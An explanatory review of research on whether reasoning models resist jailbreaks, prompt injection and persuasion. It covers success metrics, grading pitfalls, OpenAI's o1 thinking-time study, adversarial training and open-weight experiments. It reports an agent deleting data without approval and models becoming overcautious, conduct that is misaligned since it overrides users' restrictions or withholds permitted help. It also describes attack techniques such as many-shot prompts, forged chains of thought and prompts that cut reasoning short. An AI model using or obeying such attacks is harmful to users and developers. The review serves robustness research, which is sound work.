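# Reasoning Capability and Vulnerability to Manipulation in Language Models

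## What reasoning and manipulation mean here, and how susceptibility is measured

A language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what should come next. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing, then train it further to follow instructions, answer questions and decline certain requests. This further training includes safety training, which teaches the model what to refuse and whose instructions to follow. Despite this training, people have found many ways to word inputs that make a model break its rules or abandon a correct answer. A model is susceptible to manipulation to the extent that such inputs work on it.

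Since late 2024, developers have increasingly built reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out intermediate steps before answering. These models do much better than earlier ones at mathematics, programming and science. Researchers have reached conflicting conclusions about whether these models are also harder to manipulate, partly because they have used "reasoning" to mean different things and have counted successful attacks in different ways.

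### Models that write before they answer

A model's chain of thought is the intermediate text it writes before its answer. To multiply 17 by 24, a model might write that 17 times 20 is 340 and 17 times 4 is 68, then give the answer, 408. Some products show this text to users, while others hide it. DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, prints its full chain of thought between special markers.

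Generating text takes computation, so a longer chain of thought uses more computation per answer. Researchers call this inference-time compute, to distinguish it from the much larger amount that developers use once, for training. Many models let the user ask for more or less of it. Some have a thinking mode, a setting that turns the chain of thought on or off within the same model.

### Three senses of "reasoning capability"

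Reasoning capability can mean skill at hard problems, which researchers measure with tests such as GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. It can also mean whether a model writes a chain of thought, or how long that chain is. Skill and length often increase together, but a model can answer correctly from memory without writing a chain, or write a very long chain that ends in a mistake.

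People also use the phrase to mean that the chain really produces the answer, which is harder to observe. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines this causally, calling reasoning faithful when the prompt affects the answer through the chain. The chain is necessary if changing it changes the answer. In a shortcut, by contrast, a misleading hint in the prompt changes the answer, but the chain never mentions the hint. Shortcuts matter here because a misleading hint is a small manipulation. If it affects the answer without passing through the written steps, writing more steps may offer no protection.

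*Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) lists the usual tests for whether a model's chain of thought affects its answer. A researcher can ask for the answer with no reasoning, or replace the reasoning with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same, the chain was probably unnecessary.

A more direct approach is to look inside the model. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI (anyone can download and run its parameters). They took chains of thought, cut them off at various points, and tried to predict the final answer in three ways:

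1. They trained a small classifier, called a probe, to read the answer off the model's internal activity.
2. They made the model answer on the spot.
3. They gave the chain so far to another language model and asked whether it had settled on an answer yet.

On MMLU-Redux, a test that mostly calls for recall, the probe could often identify the final answer near the start of the chain, long before the outside reader could. In effect, the model had settled on its answer but kept writing as if it had not. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of hard questions, the two kinds of prediction improved at more similar rates. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between the rates at which the probe and the reader gained accuracy over the chain, where zero means the rates were equal. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The contrast between the tests was weaker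 for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 and 0.227.

So the same model may need its chain of thought for one question and not for another. These were all multiple-choice questions, and it is unclear how far the finding applies to refusing a request. But if recognising an obviously harmful request is more like recall than like graduate physics, a long chain before a refusal could have very little effect on the decision.

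### Kinds of manipulation

In this report, manipulation means any input designed to make a model act against its instructions or rules, or drop a correct answer, without giving it a good reason to. This working definition is looser than those philosophers give. It excludes sound arguments, because a model that corrects itself after hearing one has done what it should.

Experimenters have mostly studied four kinds of manipulation. A jailbreak is an input by which a user gets a model to do something it learned to refuse in safety training. For example, a user might get a model trained not to swear to do so by asking for a scene with a foul-mouthed pirate. In a prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in material the model reads. The owner of a recipe site might hide a line in the page telling any AI system that summarises it to recommend a certain brand of saucepan. Nasr, Carlini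 and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguish the two by whose intent the attack goes against, which is the model designer's in a jailbreak and the user's in a prompt injection.

Persuasion uses appeals that also move people, such as flattery, claimed authority or a one-sided case. A user might cite an invented professor of geography to get a model to agree that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Conversational pressure can be as simple as repeated doubt. After the model correctly gives 7 times 8 as 56, the user keeps saying that this looks wrong until the model gives way. The categories overlap, since many jailbreaks are also attempts at persuasion.

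Reasoning could plausibly make a model either less or more vulnerable to manipulation. A model that works through a request step by step has more opportunity to notice a trick and to check the request against its rules. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya et al., 2025), an OpenAI study, says that a model needs to tell instructions apart from data, have rules that settle the case, know those rules, and apply them to cases unlike any in its training. The study expects longer thinking to help with applying the rules, but makes no such claim about the other requirements. On the other side, *Weakest Link in the Chain* (Krishna, Rastogi and Galinkin, 2025) points out that step-by-step text may arrive at a justification for breaking a rule, and that a visible chain shows an attacker how the model reaches its decisions. A model also needs competence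 to follow complicated instructions, including an attacker's. These arguments don't establish how large the effects are, so experiments are needed to measure them.

### Rates, and what they are rates of

The most common measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the intended result. The name is a little misleading because researchers often count goals rather than individual responses, as *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) explains. If an attacker tries each of 50 forbidden requests several times, a request counts as a success when any one of the tries works.

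Some studies instead report a compliance rate, the share of requests that the model carries out. For requests the model should refuse, this is nearly the same as the attack success rate. For ordinary requests, a high compliance rate is desirable. A sensible study reports results for both kinds of request, because a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero but is useless. Anthropic reports both in its July 2026 system card (a safety and capability report) for its model Claude Opus 5. In a test of computer-security requests, the model refused 89% of the malicious ones and carried out 99.8% of the benign and borderline ones.

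Studies of conversational pressure use the flip rate, the share of initially correct answers that a model abandons. Because the number of initially correct answers differs between models, a model can abandon more correct answers than another and still have a lower flip rate. For example, a strong model that answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and then abandons 18 of those answers has a flip rate of 20%, while a weak model that answers 50 correctly and abandons 15 has a flip rate of 30%. The strong model also ends with more correct answers, 72 compared with 35.

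### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

1 − (1 − p)^K

If each try succeeds with probability p, all K tries fail with probability (1 − p)^K, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. An attack that succeeds 5% of the time therefore has a 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%, chance of succeeding at least once in 10 tries. In 100 tries the chance is more than 99%, even though the model is no weaker on the hundredth try than on the first.

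Real attempts are seldom independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates that the security firm Gray Swan measured on an earlier Claude model. They are a good comparison because close to 5% of single attempts succeeded.

| Tries | Formula, p = 5% | Formula, p = 4.7% | Measured on Claude Opus 4.5 |
|--|--|--|--|
| 1 | 5% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
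| 10 | 40% | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 99% | 63% |

The formula is roughly right for ten tries but gives far too high a figure for a hundred, probably because attacks succeed easily on some targets and almost never on others. Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 5 operating a computer through its screen show a more extreme version of this pattern. The attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios and succeeded in 0.54% of all attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, about nine of the scenarios would have had at least one success. Instead, all of the roughly 15 successes came from one scenario.

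A success rate means little without the number of tries behind it. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) re-examines a well-known result in which one jailbreak method scored 89% and a rival 31%. The winning method's score used the best of 392 responses per request, while the rival's used a single response. With 392 tries, a method with a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. Chouldechova and colleagues also gave 160 requests to Llama 2, an older open-weight model from Meta, without any jailbreak, repeating each request 50 times at a setting that makes the model's output more random. At least one response counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 purpose-built jailbreaks in an earlier study had reached 88%, though with a somewhat different grader.

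### Attackers who adapt

An attacker's resources include the number of tries, the length of the prompt, the number of planted instructions, and the computing time spent refining an attack. Zaremba and colleagues vary these resources along with the model's thinking time. This is a better design than fixing either, since a model might withstand an attack that uses few resources but fail against one that uses more.

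A fixed attacker uses a ready-made list of attacks, while an adaptive attacker revises its attacks based on how the model responds. Adaptive attacks can succeed far more often. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, most of which had originally been reported to hold attack success rates near zero. Attacks tuned to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Against two defences that mark off or repeat the user's real instructions, the success rate rose from as low as 1% with a fixed list to above 95%. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found a smaller gap. Across the defences it tested on Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, the best fixed attack succeeded 21.7% of the time on average and the best adaptive attack 41.8%.

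A low attack success rate on a fixed list of attacks may therefore mean only that the model's developers had seen the list. Tests with adaptive attackers can overstate susceptibility, as Anthropic notes about its own tests, because a real attacker usually does not know the exact setting in advance and faces a greater risk of detection with each attempt.

### Grading by another model

Researchers generally use a program to decide whether each attack worked, because there are thousands of responses to read. The program may simply search for refusal phrases, or it may be another language model given written criteria.

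The choice of grading method can affect the measured success rate more than anything else. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight jailbreak methods on three open-weight models and graded the results in several ways. One method, which translates requests into languages that are rare in training data, succeeded 96.0% of the time when graded by a search for refusal phrases, but 2.7% of the time when graded by a language model that checked whether the response was specific and convincing. Of 50 final responses they examined from one of the models, 31 only translated the request back into English, without refusing or helping.

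A grader that is equally accurate on two models can still favour one of them. Chouldechova and colleagues show this with simple algebra. Let α be the true success rate. The expected measured rate is then

(share of real successes the grader catches) × α + (share of failures it wrongly passes) × (1 − α)

Suppose manipulation attempts succeed 50% of the time against each of two models, and the grader judges 80% of attempts correctly for each model. For the first model, the grader recognizes 90% of successful attempts but also counts 30% of failed attempts as successes, so the measured success rate is 60%. For the second, it recognizes 76% of successful attempts and counts 16% of failed ones as successes, so the measured rate is 46%. The measured rates differ by 14 points even though the two models are equally susceptible.

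Grading errors may distort comparisons between reasoning models and ordinary ones, because their responses may differ in length and style. Chouldechova and colleagues cite evidence that measured success rates vary with response length, plausibly because graders make different mistakes on long responses. Tests are safest when success is beyond dispute. In some of the OpenAI experiments, the attacker tried to make the model output the number 42 instead of the answer to a sum, which anyone can check. It is much less clear whether a response about plagiarism gives real help or only general information, and Zaremba and colleagues report that even human graders often disagree about such cases.

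### Three kinds of comparison

To find out whether reasoning makes a difference, researchers have to compare something with something else. They have done so in three ways.

The simplest method is to compare different models and see whether the better reasoners are harder to manipulate. But such models differ in almost everything, including size, age, training data, and above all how much work their developers put into safety training. Anthropic's system card reports that, on a set of 1,130 prompt injections, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 43.9% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Both models used a chain of thought, so its mere presence cannot explain the gap. The conditions were not quite equal either, since Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and the others through public services that may have had some.

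A closer comparison tests a reasoning model against a related non-reasoning model. Krishna and colleagues did this with three pairs, which show how hard it is to find a true match. They paired the reasoning model QwQ-32B with a version of Qwen2.5 specialised for writing code, and Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.3 with a 49-billion-parameter version from NVIDIA. DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 are the same size, but R1 had a further round of training. That round taught it to write chains of thought, and may also have strengthened or weakened its tendency to refuse. If R1 resists an attack better or worse than V3, we cannot tell from this comparison alone whether the chain of thought or the training caused the difference.

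The third comparison gives one model more or less time to think. Zaremba and colleagues did this with OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, and Anthropic does it by running a model with thinking mode on and off. Changing the amount of thinking doesn't change the model's parameters, so this comparison, unlike the other two, keeps the training data, model size and safety training constant.

More thinking usually makes a model more skilful, so an experiment that varies the length of thinking usually varies skill too. The experiment also measures only what the chain of thought adds after training, not the effects of the training itself. A model trained mainly with thinking on might do badly with it off just because of that training.

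Even when training is held constant, thinking can make a model more or less susceptible. In coding tasks, 7.03% of prompt injections succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8 with thinking on, and 17.44% with thinking off. In a web browser, the rate was higher with thinking (31.5%) than without (17.8%). The model's parameters were the same throughout, so the reversal must come from the tasks and attacks, which differed between the two tests. For Claude Opus 5, the coding rates were 0.56% with thinking and 0.41% without, or about 45 and 33 successes in 8,000 attempts each. At rates this low, a few easily broken scenarios can determine which setting looks safer. Its successor, Claude Opus 5.5, did as well or better on every prompt injection test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model.

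## OpenAI's test of longer thinking on its o1 models

The claim that thinking protects a model from attack comes mainly from a January 2025 study in which Zaremba and colleagues tested o1-preview and o1-mini, OpenAI's first two reasoning models. They varied how long each model thought, attacked it in several ways, and found that in many of the tests attacks almost stopped working once the model thought for long enough. The result stood out because making models larger had improved them in many other ways but seemed to have done little for their resistance to attack.

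### What size had and had not done

Adversarial robustness is resistance to deliberately misleading inputs. Much of the early research concerned programs that classify images, which can mistake one object for another because of changes too small for a person to see. Nicholas Carlini, a leading researcher in the field, summed up its record in a 2024 talk: "we wrote over 9,000 papers in ten years and got nowhere."

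The best defence available was adversarial training, which means training a model on attacked inputs until it gives the right answer anyway. Ordinary training looks for the model f with the smallest average error on inputs x with correct answers y. Adversarial training looks for the model with the smallest average error after an attacker has made the most damaging change t from some set T:

minimise over f: average of [ max over t in T of error(f(t(x)), y) ]

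The trouble is T. Developers have to know in advance what kinds of changes an attacker might make, and people keep inventing new ones.

Zaremba and colleagues relied on two earlier studies for the effect of model size. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) gave each of 26 chat models a capability score that combined its results on a dozen ordinary tests. They checked whether models that ranked higher on capability, or on training computation, also ranked higher on safety tests. A correlation of 100% would mean that the two rankings were identical, and a negative correlation would mean that more capable models tended to do worse on the safety tests.

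| Safety test | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
|--|--|--|
| Jailbreaks written by people | −31.4% | −15.2% |
| Jailbreaks written and refined by a language model | −42.8% | −22.5% |
| Jailbreaks that append an optimised string | −28.4% | −9.2% |
| Older test: trick questions about what a text implies | 81.5% | 86.1% |
| Older test: typos, paraphrases and distracting sentences | 65.5% | 69.2% |

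More capable models had become much better at the older tests, but not at resisting jailbreaks. Zaremba and colleagues cite this as a negative correlation between robustness and pretraining compute (the computation used in a model's first and largest round of training), which slightly overstates the evidence. Ren and colleagues had compute figures for only 21 of the models, and with so few, a correlation has to reach about 43% in either direction before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The safer conclusion is that more compute had not visibly helped.

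Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, tested the effect of size more directly, using families of models that differ mainly in size. They trained each model to sort texts into two classes, then added a short string to the texts, optimised to make the model misclassify them. On film reviews, the attack worked almost every time against the smallest Pythia model (7.6 million parameters) and less than 20% of the time against the largest (about 12 billion). But on spam emails, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million, and on a task about word lengths, size made no clear difference.

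None of these classifiers had gone through safety training. When Howe and colleagues sent harmful requests to safety-trained versions of Qwen2.5, resistance improved with every increase in model size. They attribute this to larger models learning more from each example in safety training. Size may well help, then, when a model is also learning what to refuse. This weakens the case that longer thinking helps and greater size doesn't, because the o1 models had also gone through safety training.

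### The design of the o1 experiments

In most of their experiments, Zaremba and colleagues varied both the attacker's effort and the model's thinking time, and measured the attacks' success rate at each combination. They increased thinking time with the same control that OpenAI uses to improve o1's performance on ordinary tasks. They did not train the models against the attacks, and they added defensive prompts only in the image tests.

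The simplest tasks were arithmetic. The prompt tells the model to ignore everything between two markers, where the attacker can write anything except the closing marker. The problem comes after the closing marker and might be a sum, a multiplication, or a harder question from a collection called MATH. The attacker wants the model to answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer. These goals make the results easy to interpret because an ordinary slip in arithmetic will seldom produce exactly the number the attacker wants, so a model can't get a better robustness score just by making fewer mistakes.

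Four other kinds of task came closer to real use:

- In the rule-following task, the attacker tried to make the model break certain rules from OpenAI's own guidelines, chosen because it is clear when a response breaks them.
- In the web task, the model got a factual question and a page containing the answer, to which the researchers had added instructions to output the word "COMPROMISED".
- The misuse requests came from StrongREJECT, a public collection of requests that models should refuse.
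- The image task asked a version of o1 with vision to name what was in a picture that was hard to classify, either naturally or because someone had altered its pixels.

The attacks also differed. A many-shot attack fills the prompt with examples of a model doing what the attacker wants, and the attacker's effort is measured by the length of the prompt. In another attack, a small reasoning model acted as the attacker, reading a description of each failure and trying again, up to 25 times. The most powerful attack used soft tokens, where the attacker has access to the model's parameters and directly adjusts the numbers that represent words inside the model instead of choosing words. Ordinary users of o1 could not do this, but it gives some idea of how bad an attack could get.

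### Where success fell towards zero

In the arithmetic tasks, longer many-shot attacks succeeded more often, but at any given length their success rate fell towards zero as thinking time increased. More thinking also helped the models resist the AI attacker in both arithmetic and rule following.

One published chain of thought illustrates how this could work. The prompt contained 22 examples in which the answer to every problem was 42. The model considered whether to continue the pattern, then returned to the instruction to ignore the marked text and worked out that 66 times 53 is 3,498. With less room to write, it might have answered 42.

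A second example fits that account less well. Under attack from a single soft token, the model correctly worked out that the answer to a problem was 259 and reasoned that it should ignore the marked text, but then answered 42. The attack changed the answer without corrupting the chain of thought. More thinking time did make soft tokens less successful on nearly all the arithmetic tasks, though an attacker who could use enough of them still did well at the thinking levels that Zaremba and colleagues tried.

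On the web task, the attack's success rate fell to zero in most settings. The researchers also tried a longer browsing session, with the planted instruction in the last of several results. The success rate again came close to zero beyond a certain amount of thinking. Repeating the instruction up to 256 times barely helped the attacker, possibly because the model took other steps between reading the page and answering. If so, the result reflects a weak attack rather than a strong defence.

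The image results are weaker evidence about manipulation. More thinking made the model more accurate on altered pictures, but also on the same pictures without the alterations, so it may just have become better at recognising objects. The altered pictures also came from other researchers, who had optimised them against Google's Bard, so an attacker working directly against o1 might have done better.

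### Judges, laws and requests without a clear answer

The results for misuse requests were mixed. The researchers combined 60 requests with 35 known jailbreaks and scored the model on the worst tenth of its responses to each request. By this measure, robustness rose almost steadily with thinking time. A many-shot attack succeeded less than 5% of the time. But the same attack succeeded up to 25% of the time when the researchers rephrased the requests as questions about the past, and longer thinking brought no visible improvement. The AI attacker, which could rewrite requests freely, needed only a few attempts to succeed at every thinking level.

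Zaremba and colleagues explain the difference by comparing the model to a judge applying laws. More time can help a judge avoid a careless ruling, but it can't close a loophole in the law. The arithmetic tasks have a clear rule, because the prompt tells the model to ignore the marked text. The rule is less clear when someone asks how people got away with plagiarism in the past. The model answered that question by describing copying without credit and rewording without citation. The automatic grader counted this response as help with wrongdoing, but the researchers found nothing illegal in it.

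The AI attacker exploited this sort of gap. One of the first things it usually tried was removing any sign of bad intent from the request. Much of the information in question has innocent uses, so a model that answers the reworded request may be following OpenAI's policy. But the grader compared the response with the original request and recorded a successful attack, so some of the recorded successes may be grading errors.

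Zaremba and colleagues say a model needs four things to behave safely under attack, and they expect thinking to help only with the last, applying the rules to unfamiliar cases. The arithmetic prompts supply the other three. Markers separate instructions from data, a single rule without exceptions settles every case, and the prompt includes that rule. These tasks therefore measure almost only how well the model applies the rule. A stranger's question about medicines is much harder to handle, because the model may have to guess why the person is asking, and its rules may not cover what to do when it can only guess.

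This explanation is plausible, but the researchers identified the past-tense requests as ambiguous only after seeing that thinking had not helped. If researchers can call a task ambiguous whenever thinking fails, no result could count against the explanation. The rule-following task partly answers this worry, since its rules are in ordinary language and thinking did help there. A better test would have people sort misuse requests into clear and unclear cases before researchers attack the model.

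### Forty human attackers

The researchers also had forty people try to get o1-preview to break its content policies on erotic content, illicit behaviour, extremism and self-harm. The model ran at five levels of thinking, in random order, and the attackers did not know which level they were facing. They rotated between batches so that each level was tested with a variety of tactics.

In the first phase, the researchers collected 20 successful prompts for each level. In the second, they tested each level with the 80 prompts that had worked at the other four.

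| Thinking level | 1 (lowest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (highest) |
|--|--|--|--|--|--|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Share of 80 transferred prompts that worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

An attacker needed about twice as many attempts at the highest thinking level as at the lowest. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 9% at the lowest level and 4% at the highest. Someone with 50 attempts at the highest level would still have roughly a 90% chance of succeeding at least once, so longer thinking did not come close to stopping a persistent attacker.

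The averages are also rough, because each is based on only 20 successes. Under the same assumption, the standard error is about 2 attempts at the lowest level and 5 at the highest. The difference between these two levels is probably real, but it could be much smaller or larger than the table shows. Levels 2 to 4 are indistinguishable from one another.

The transfer figures have a different problem, which is that the prompts varied between levels. The lowest level was tested on prompts that had worked when the model was thinking more, and the highest level on prompts that had worked when it was thinking less. The first set probably contained stronger attacks. Sixty of the 80 prompts were the same for both levels, so this probably does not explain the whole drop from 36% to 19%, but it could explain part of it.

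Still, this test complicates the simple split between clear and unclear rules. Content policies are a prime example of rules with grey areas, yet thinking helped at least somewhat. The results may differ because human experts judged the responses, or because human attackers pursued loopholes less single-mindedly than the AI attacker.

### More thinking can help the attacker at first

On some tasks, attacks succeeded more often and then less often as the model was given more time to think. For example, when the attacker wanted seven times the correct answer, the model had to solve the problem and then multiply the result by seven. With very little time, it couldn't do this, so the attack failed. With somewhat more time it could, and attacks succeeded more often. With still more time, the model kept to the original instruction, and the success rate fell towards zero.

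A low success rate can therefore mean that the model is too weak to carry out the attack. This matters when comparing experiments, because a study that covers only the rising part of the curve will show that thinking makes a model easier to manipulate. That result holds for the model and settings tested, but it would be wrong to extend the trend further.

### Attacks on the thinking itself

If thinking protects a model, an attacker has a reason to prevent it. Zaremba and colleagues tested this with a prompt, found by human testers, that gets a model to cut its reasoning short. They added the prompt to a 64-example many-shot attack and compared the results with those of the same attack without it. With the prompt, o1-mini did much less thinking and the attack succeeded more often, in some settings by more than 25 percentage points. o1-preview was much more resistant, although a different prompt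 might have worked on it.

The curves in the main experiments show what happens when the model thinks for a given time, which a developer can request but can't guarantee. Because an attacker can reduce that time, longer thinking protects the model less than the curves suggest, though a developer can easily detect unusually short thinking. The researchers also checked whether their other attacks had worked by shortening the model's thinking. In most cases the attacks hardly changed how long the model thought, and in some it thought for longer.

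At every requested level of thinking except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases where the model thought longest than in cases of median length. The researchers call this "nerd sniping", a joke term for distracting a clever person with an absorbing puzzle, and say that the model seemed to get stuck in unproductive loops. In some cases the AI attacker found such distractions by itself.

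This is compatible with the main result because the researchers chose the requested level of thinking, while the actual length at that level depends partly on the input. A confusing input may make the model both think longer and answer wrongly, without the extra thinking causing the error. Simply comparing long chains of thought with short ones could therefore give the opposite result from setting the thinking level, even on the same model.

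### How far the result carries

The experiments covered only two closely related OpenAI models. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, have since found a similar benefit in smaller open-weight models, but longer reasoning made those models less robust when the attacker could access it. It is also hard to judge from the o1 study how much compute the protection takes, because the graphs mostly show thinking time on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step multiplies the compute, and the test with human attackers reports compute only as levels 1 to 5.

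The lack of training against the attacks is a strength, because the improvement then came from thinking and might extend to attacks nobody has foreseen. But thinking might not protect a model with no safety training. In some of the published examples, o1 starts its chain of thought by recalling that its answer must comply with OpenAI's policies, so it had evidently learned to think about rules. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) supports this caution with experiments in which extra inference-time compute added the most robustness to models that were already robust.

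Another objection is that these results are an example of what Ren and colleagues' paper title calls "safetywashing", or presenting a gain in general capability as a gain in safety. Longer thinking certainly improves general capability. Zaremba and colleagues reply that their datasets are not inherently tied to capability, and that Ren and colleagues had found similar ones to be negatively correlated with it. The reply is sound for jailbreaks, but those include the misuse requests, on which thinking helped least reliably. It fails for ImageNet-A, one of the image sets, because Ren and colleagues found a 97.9% correlation between image classifiers' accuracy on it and their accuracy on ordinary pictures. It also fails to support the arithmetic tasks, because the harder problems come from MATH, one of the tests behind Ren and colleagues' capability score. For those tasks, the best answer to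 the objection is that an attack succeeds only if the model gives a particular wrong number.

### What OpenAI's later models add

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) still says that reasoning lets models "better resist attempts to bypass safety rules". But the card's robustness results mainly compare one model with the next, so they don't separate the effect of thinking from other changes between models. In an August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it runs safety evaluations at the lowest reasoning settings in use because those account for most usage.

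The closest thing to a comparison is in the system card for GPT-5.2, which had a thinking version and an instant version. On a set of hard StrongREJECT cases, OpenAI found that the thinking version did better than its predecessor, while the instant version did worse than its predecessor, partly because of grading errors. This fits the claim that thinking protects models from manipulation, but the two versions may also have differed in training.

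The prompt injection results suggest that reasoning is not enough to resist these attacks. OpenAI reports the share of known attacks that each model resisted, first in connected apps and then in a harder test with search and other tools. It gives no figure for GPT-5.5 on the second test.

| Model | Connected apps | Search and other tools |
|--|--|--|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 64.9% | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 97.1% | 56.8% |
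| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 99.8% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 91.0% |

More than half of the attacks in the harder test succeeded against GPT-5.1 Thinking, even though it was a reasoning model. Resistance also doesn't simply increase with capability. GPT-5.6 Terra, a cheaper model than Sol, resisted 94.6% of the same attacks. Sol did about as well against jailbreaks as its recent predecessors, although OpenAI treats that result as provisional.

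Much of the recent improvement seems to come from adversarial training, which the o1 study deliberately left out. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacking model that learned by trying to break other models while they learned to resist it. It could break nearly every OpenAI model up to GPT-5.5. In one set of scenarios, it found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of cases, compared with 13% for human attackers. OpenAI then used its attacks to train GPT-5.6, and Sol fails on only 0.05% of the attacker's direct injections, in which a user tries to override higher-priority instructions.

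An early version of GPT-Red also found an attack specific to reasoning models. It plants text that imitates the model's chain of thought, so the model treats the attacker's instructions as conclusions it has already reached. The attack worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI credits this improvement to training. Thinking longer is unlikely to help much if the model starts from forged reasoning.

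Attackers can also use more computation. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) found that an attacking model's success rate kept rising as it queried its target more times. The rate rose faster when the attacker could learn from each failure than when it made the same number of separate attempts. The AI attacker in the o1 study had at most 25 attempts, so a success rate near zero is weak evidence of how well an attacker with many more attempts would do.

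GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, continued the same approach. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), resistance to planted instructions rose from 96.23% to 99.79% per attempt, about an 18-fold drop in failures. On a separate benchmark from Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts per scenario succeeded 8.5% of the time, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreaks seeking help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for Sol, and credits new training techniques. These results show that training can make models that already reason far more robust. They don't show that thinking stopped mattering, since all these models reason.

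Zaremba and colleagues suggested applying their finding by having a model think longer when the stakes are high. Experience with GPT-5.6 Sol suggests doing this with care. In simulated coding work inside OpenAI, Sol rarely took seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting data without approval, but it did so more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI suspects this is partly because the model is more persistent at its highest reasoning settings. Nobody had manipulated the model in these cases, but a setting that helps an agent resist an attacker may also make it more likely to violate a restriction that its user wanted it to respect.

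## The same test on open-weight models, with the reasoning hidden and exposed

Outside researchers could not repeat OpenAI's experiments exactly, because the company published little about how it made the o1 models think longer and kept their chains of thought hidden. In July 2025, Wu and colleagues ran a similar test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose chains of thought anyone can read. Longer thinking again protected the models' final answers from some attacks, but longer chains were more likely to contain what the attacker wanted.

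### Setting the length of a chain

The models had between 8 and 32 billion parameters and came from the DeepSeek-R1, Qwen and Phi series. Two were R1 models with extra safety training.

Wu and colleagues used a method called budget forcing to control how long each model reasoned. It sets a limit in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When the reasoning reaches the limit, a program inserts the marker that ends it, and the model has to answer. If the model writes that marker early, the program replaces it with the word "Wait", which prompts the model to continue. The limits ranged from 100 to 16,000 tokens.

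The models faced three kinds of attack:

- **Planted instructions.** Each of 500 prompts gave the model a task and a text to work on, with an unrelated question planted in the text. In one, the model had to explain a law on financial reporting, and the text ended by asking what books are mostly made of. The prompt told the model to ignore any instructions in the text.
- **Secret extraction.** Each of 570 prompts contained a password and a user's attempt to get it out of the model. The prompt told the model to keep such things secret.
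- **Harmful requests.** The models received 450 requests that they should refuse, with no added instructions. Another language model judged whether they had refused.

### When only the final answer counts

QwQ-32B ignored about 35% of the planted questions with 100 tokens of thinking and about 75% with 16,000. Its success at keeping the password secret rose from about 60% to 80%, and most of the other models also improved on both tests. Refusal rates for harmful requests hardly changed. Qwen3-8B, for example, refused about 70% of them at every thinking length.

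Wu and colleagues attribute the improvement to the explicit rules in the prompts, which a model with more room to think is more likely to identify and apply. They suggest that thinking did not help with harmful requests because those are often ambiguous, much as Zaremba and colleagues had argued about o1. But the harmful requests were also the only ones without a written rule, so the experiment can't show whether the ambiguity or the missing rule mattered. Adding a written rule to these requests would help separate the two explanations.

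A third possibility is that models decide whether to refuse before they start thinking. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, trained a classifier to predict refusals from a model's internal activity at the first token of the chain. On four open-weight models its accuracy was between 76% and 88%, compared with 50% for guessing. A decision can be predictable before the model has made it, so they also kept the first fifth of a chain and had the model answer from there many times. The answers nearly always agreed on whether to refuse. Forcing the models to think past their natural stopping point changed little. This fits Boppana and colleagues' finding that models often settle on the answer to a recall question near the start of the chain.

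The gains on the other two tests may come partly from the method. A limit of 100 tokens can cut off a model's reasoning partway, so some of the improvement at higher limits may just be recovery from that interruption. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a review of ways to spend more computation on an answer, recommends testing models the way people actually run them, which would mean letting them stop on their own.

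Longer thinking can also make a model more cautious overall. *Leaky Thoughts* (Green, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) used budget forcing on three models acting as personal assistants. Each model had a user's profile and had to decide whether to share a detail from it, such as the user's age, for a purpose such as booking a restaurant. When the thinking limit rose from 175 to 1,050 tokens, the privacy score of the models' answers rose by an average of 9.85 percentage points. But two of the three models also shared fewer of the details they should have shared, by 7.8 and 3.5 points. Wu and colleagues' robustness scores count only whether the attack failed, so they would not show this kind of overcaution.

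### When the chain counts too

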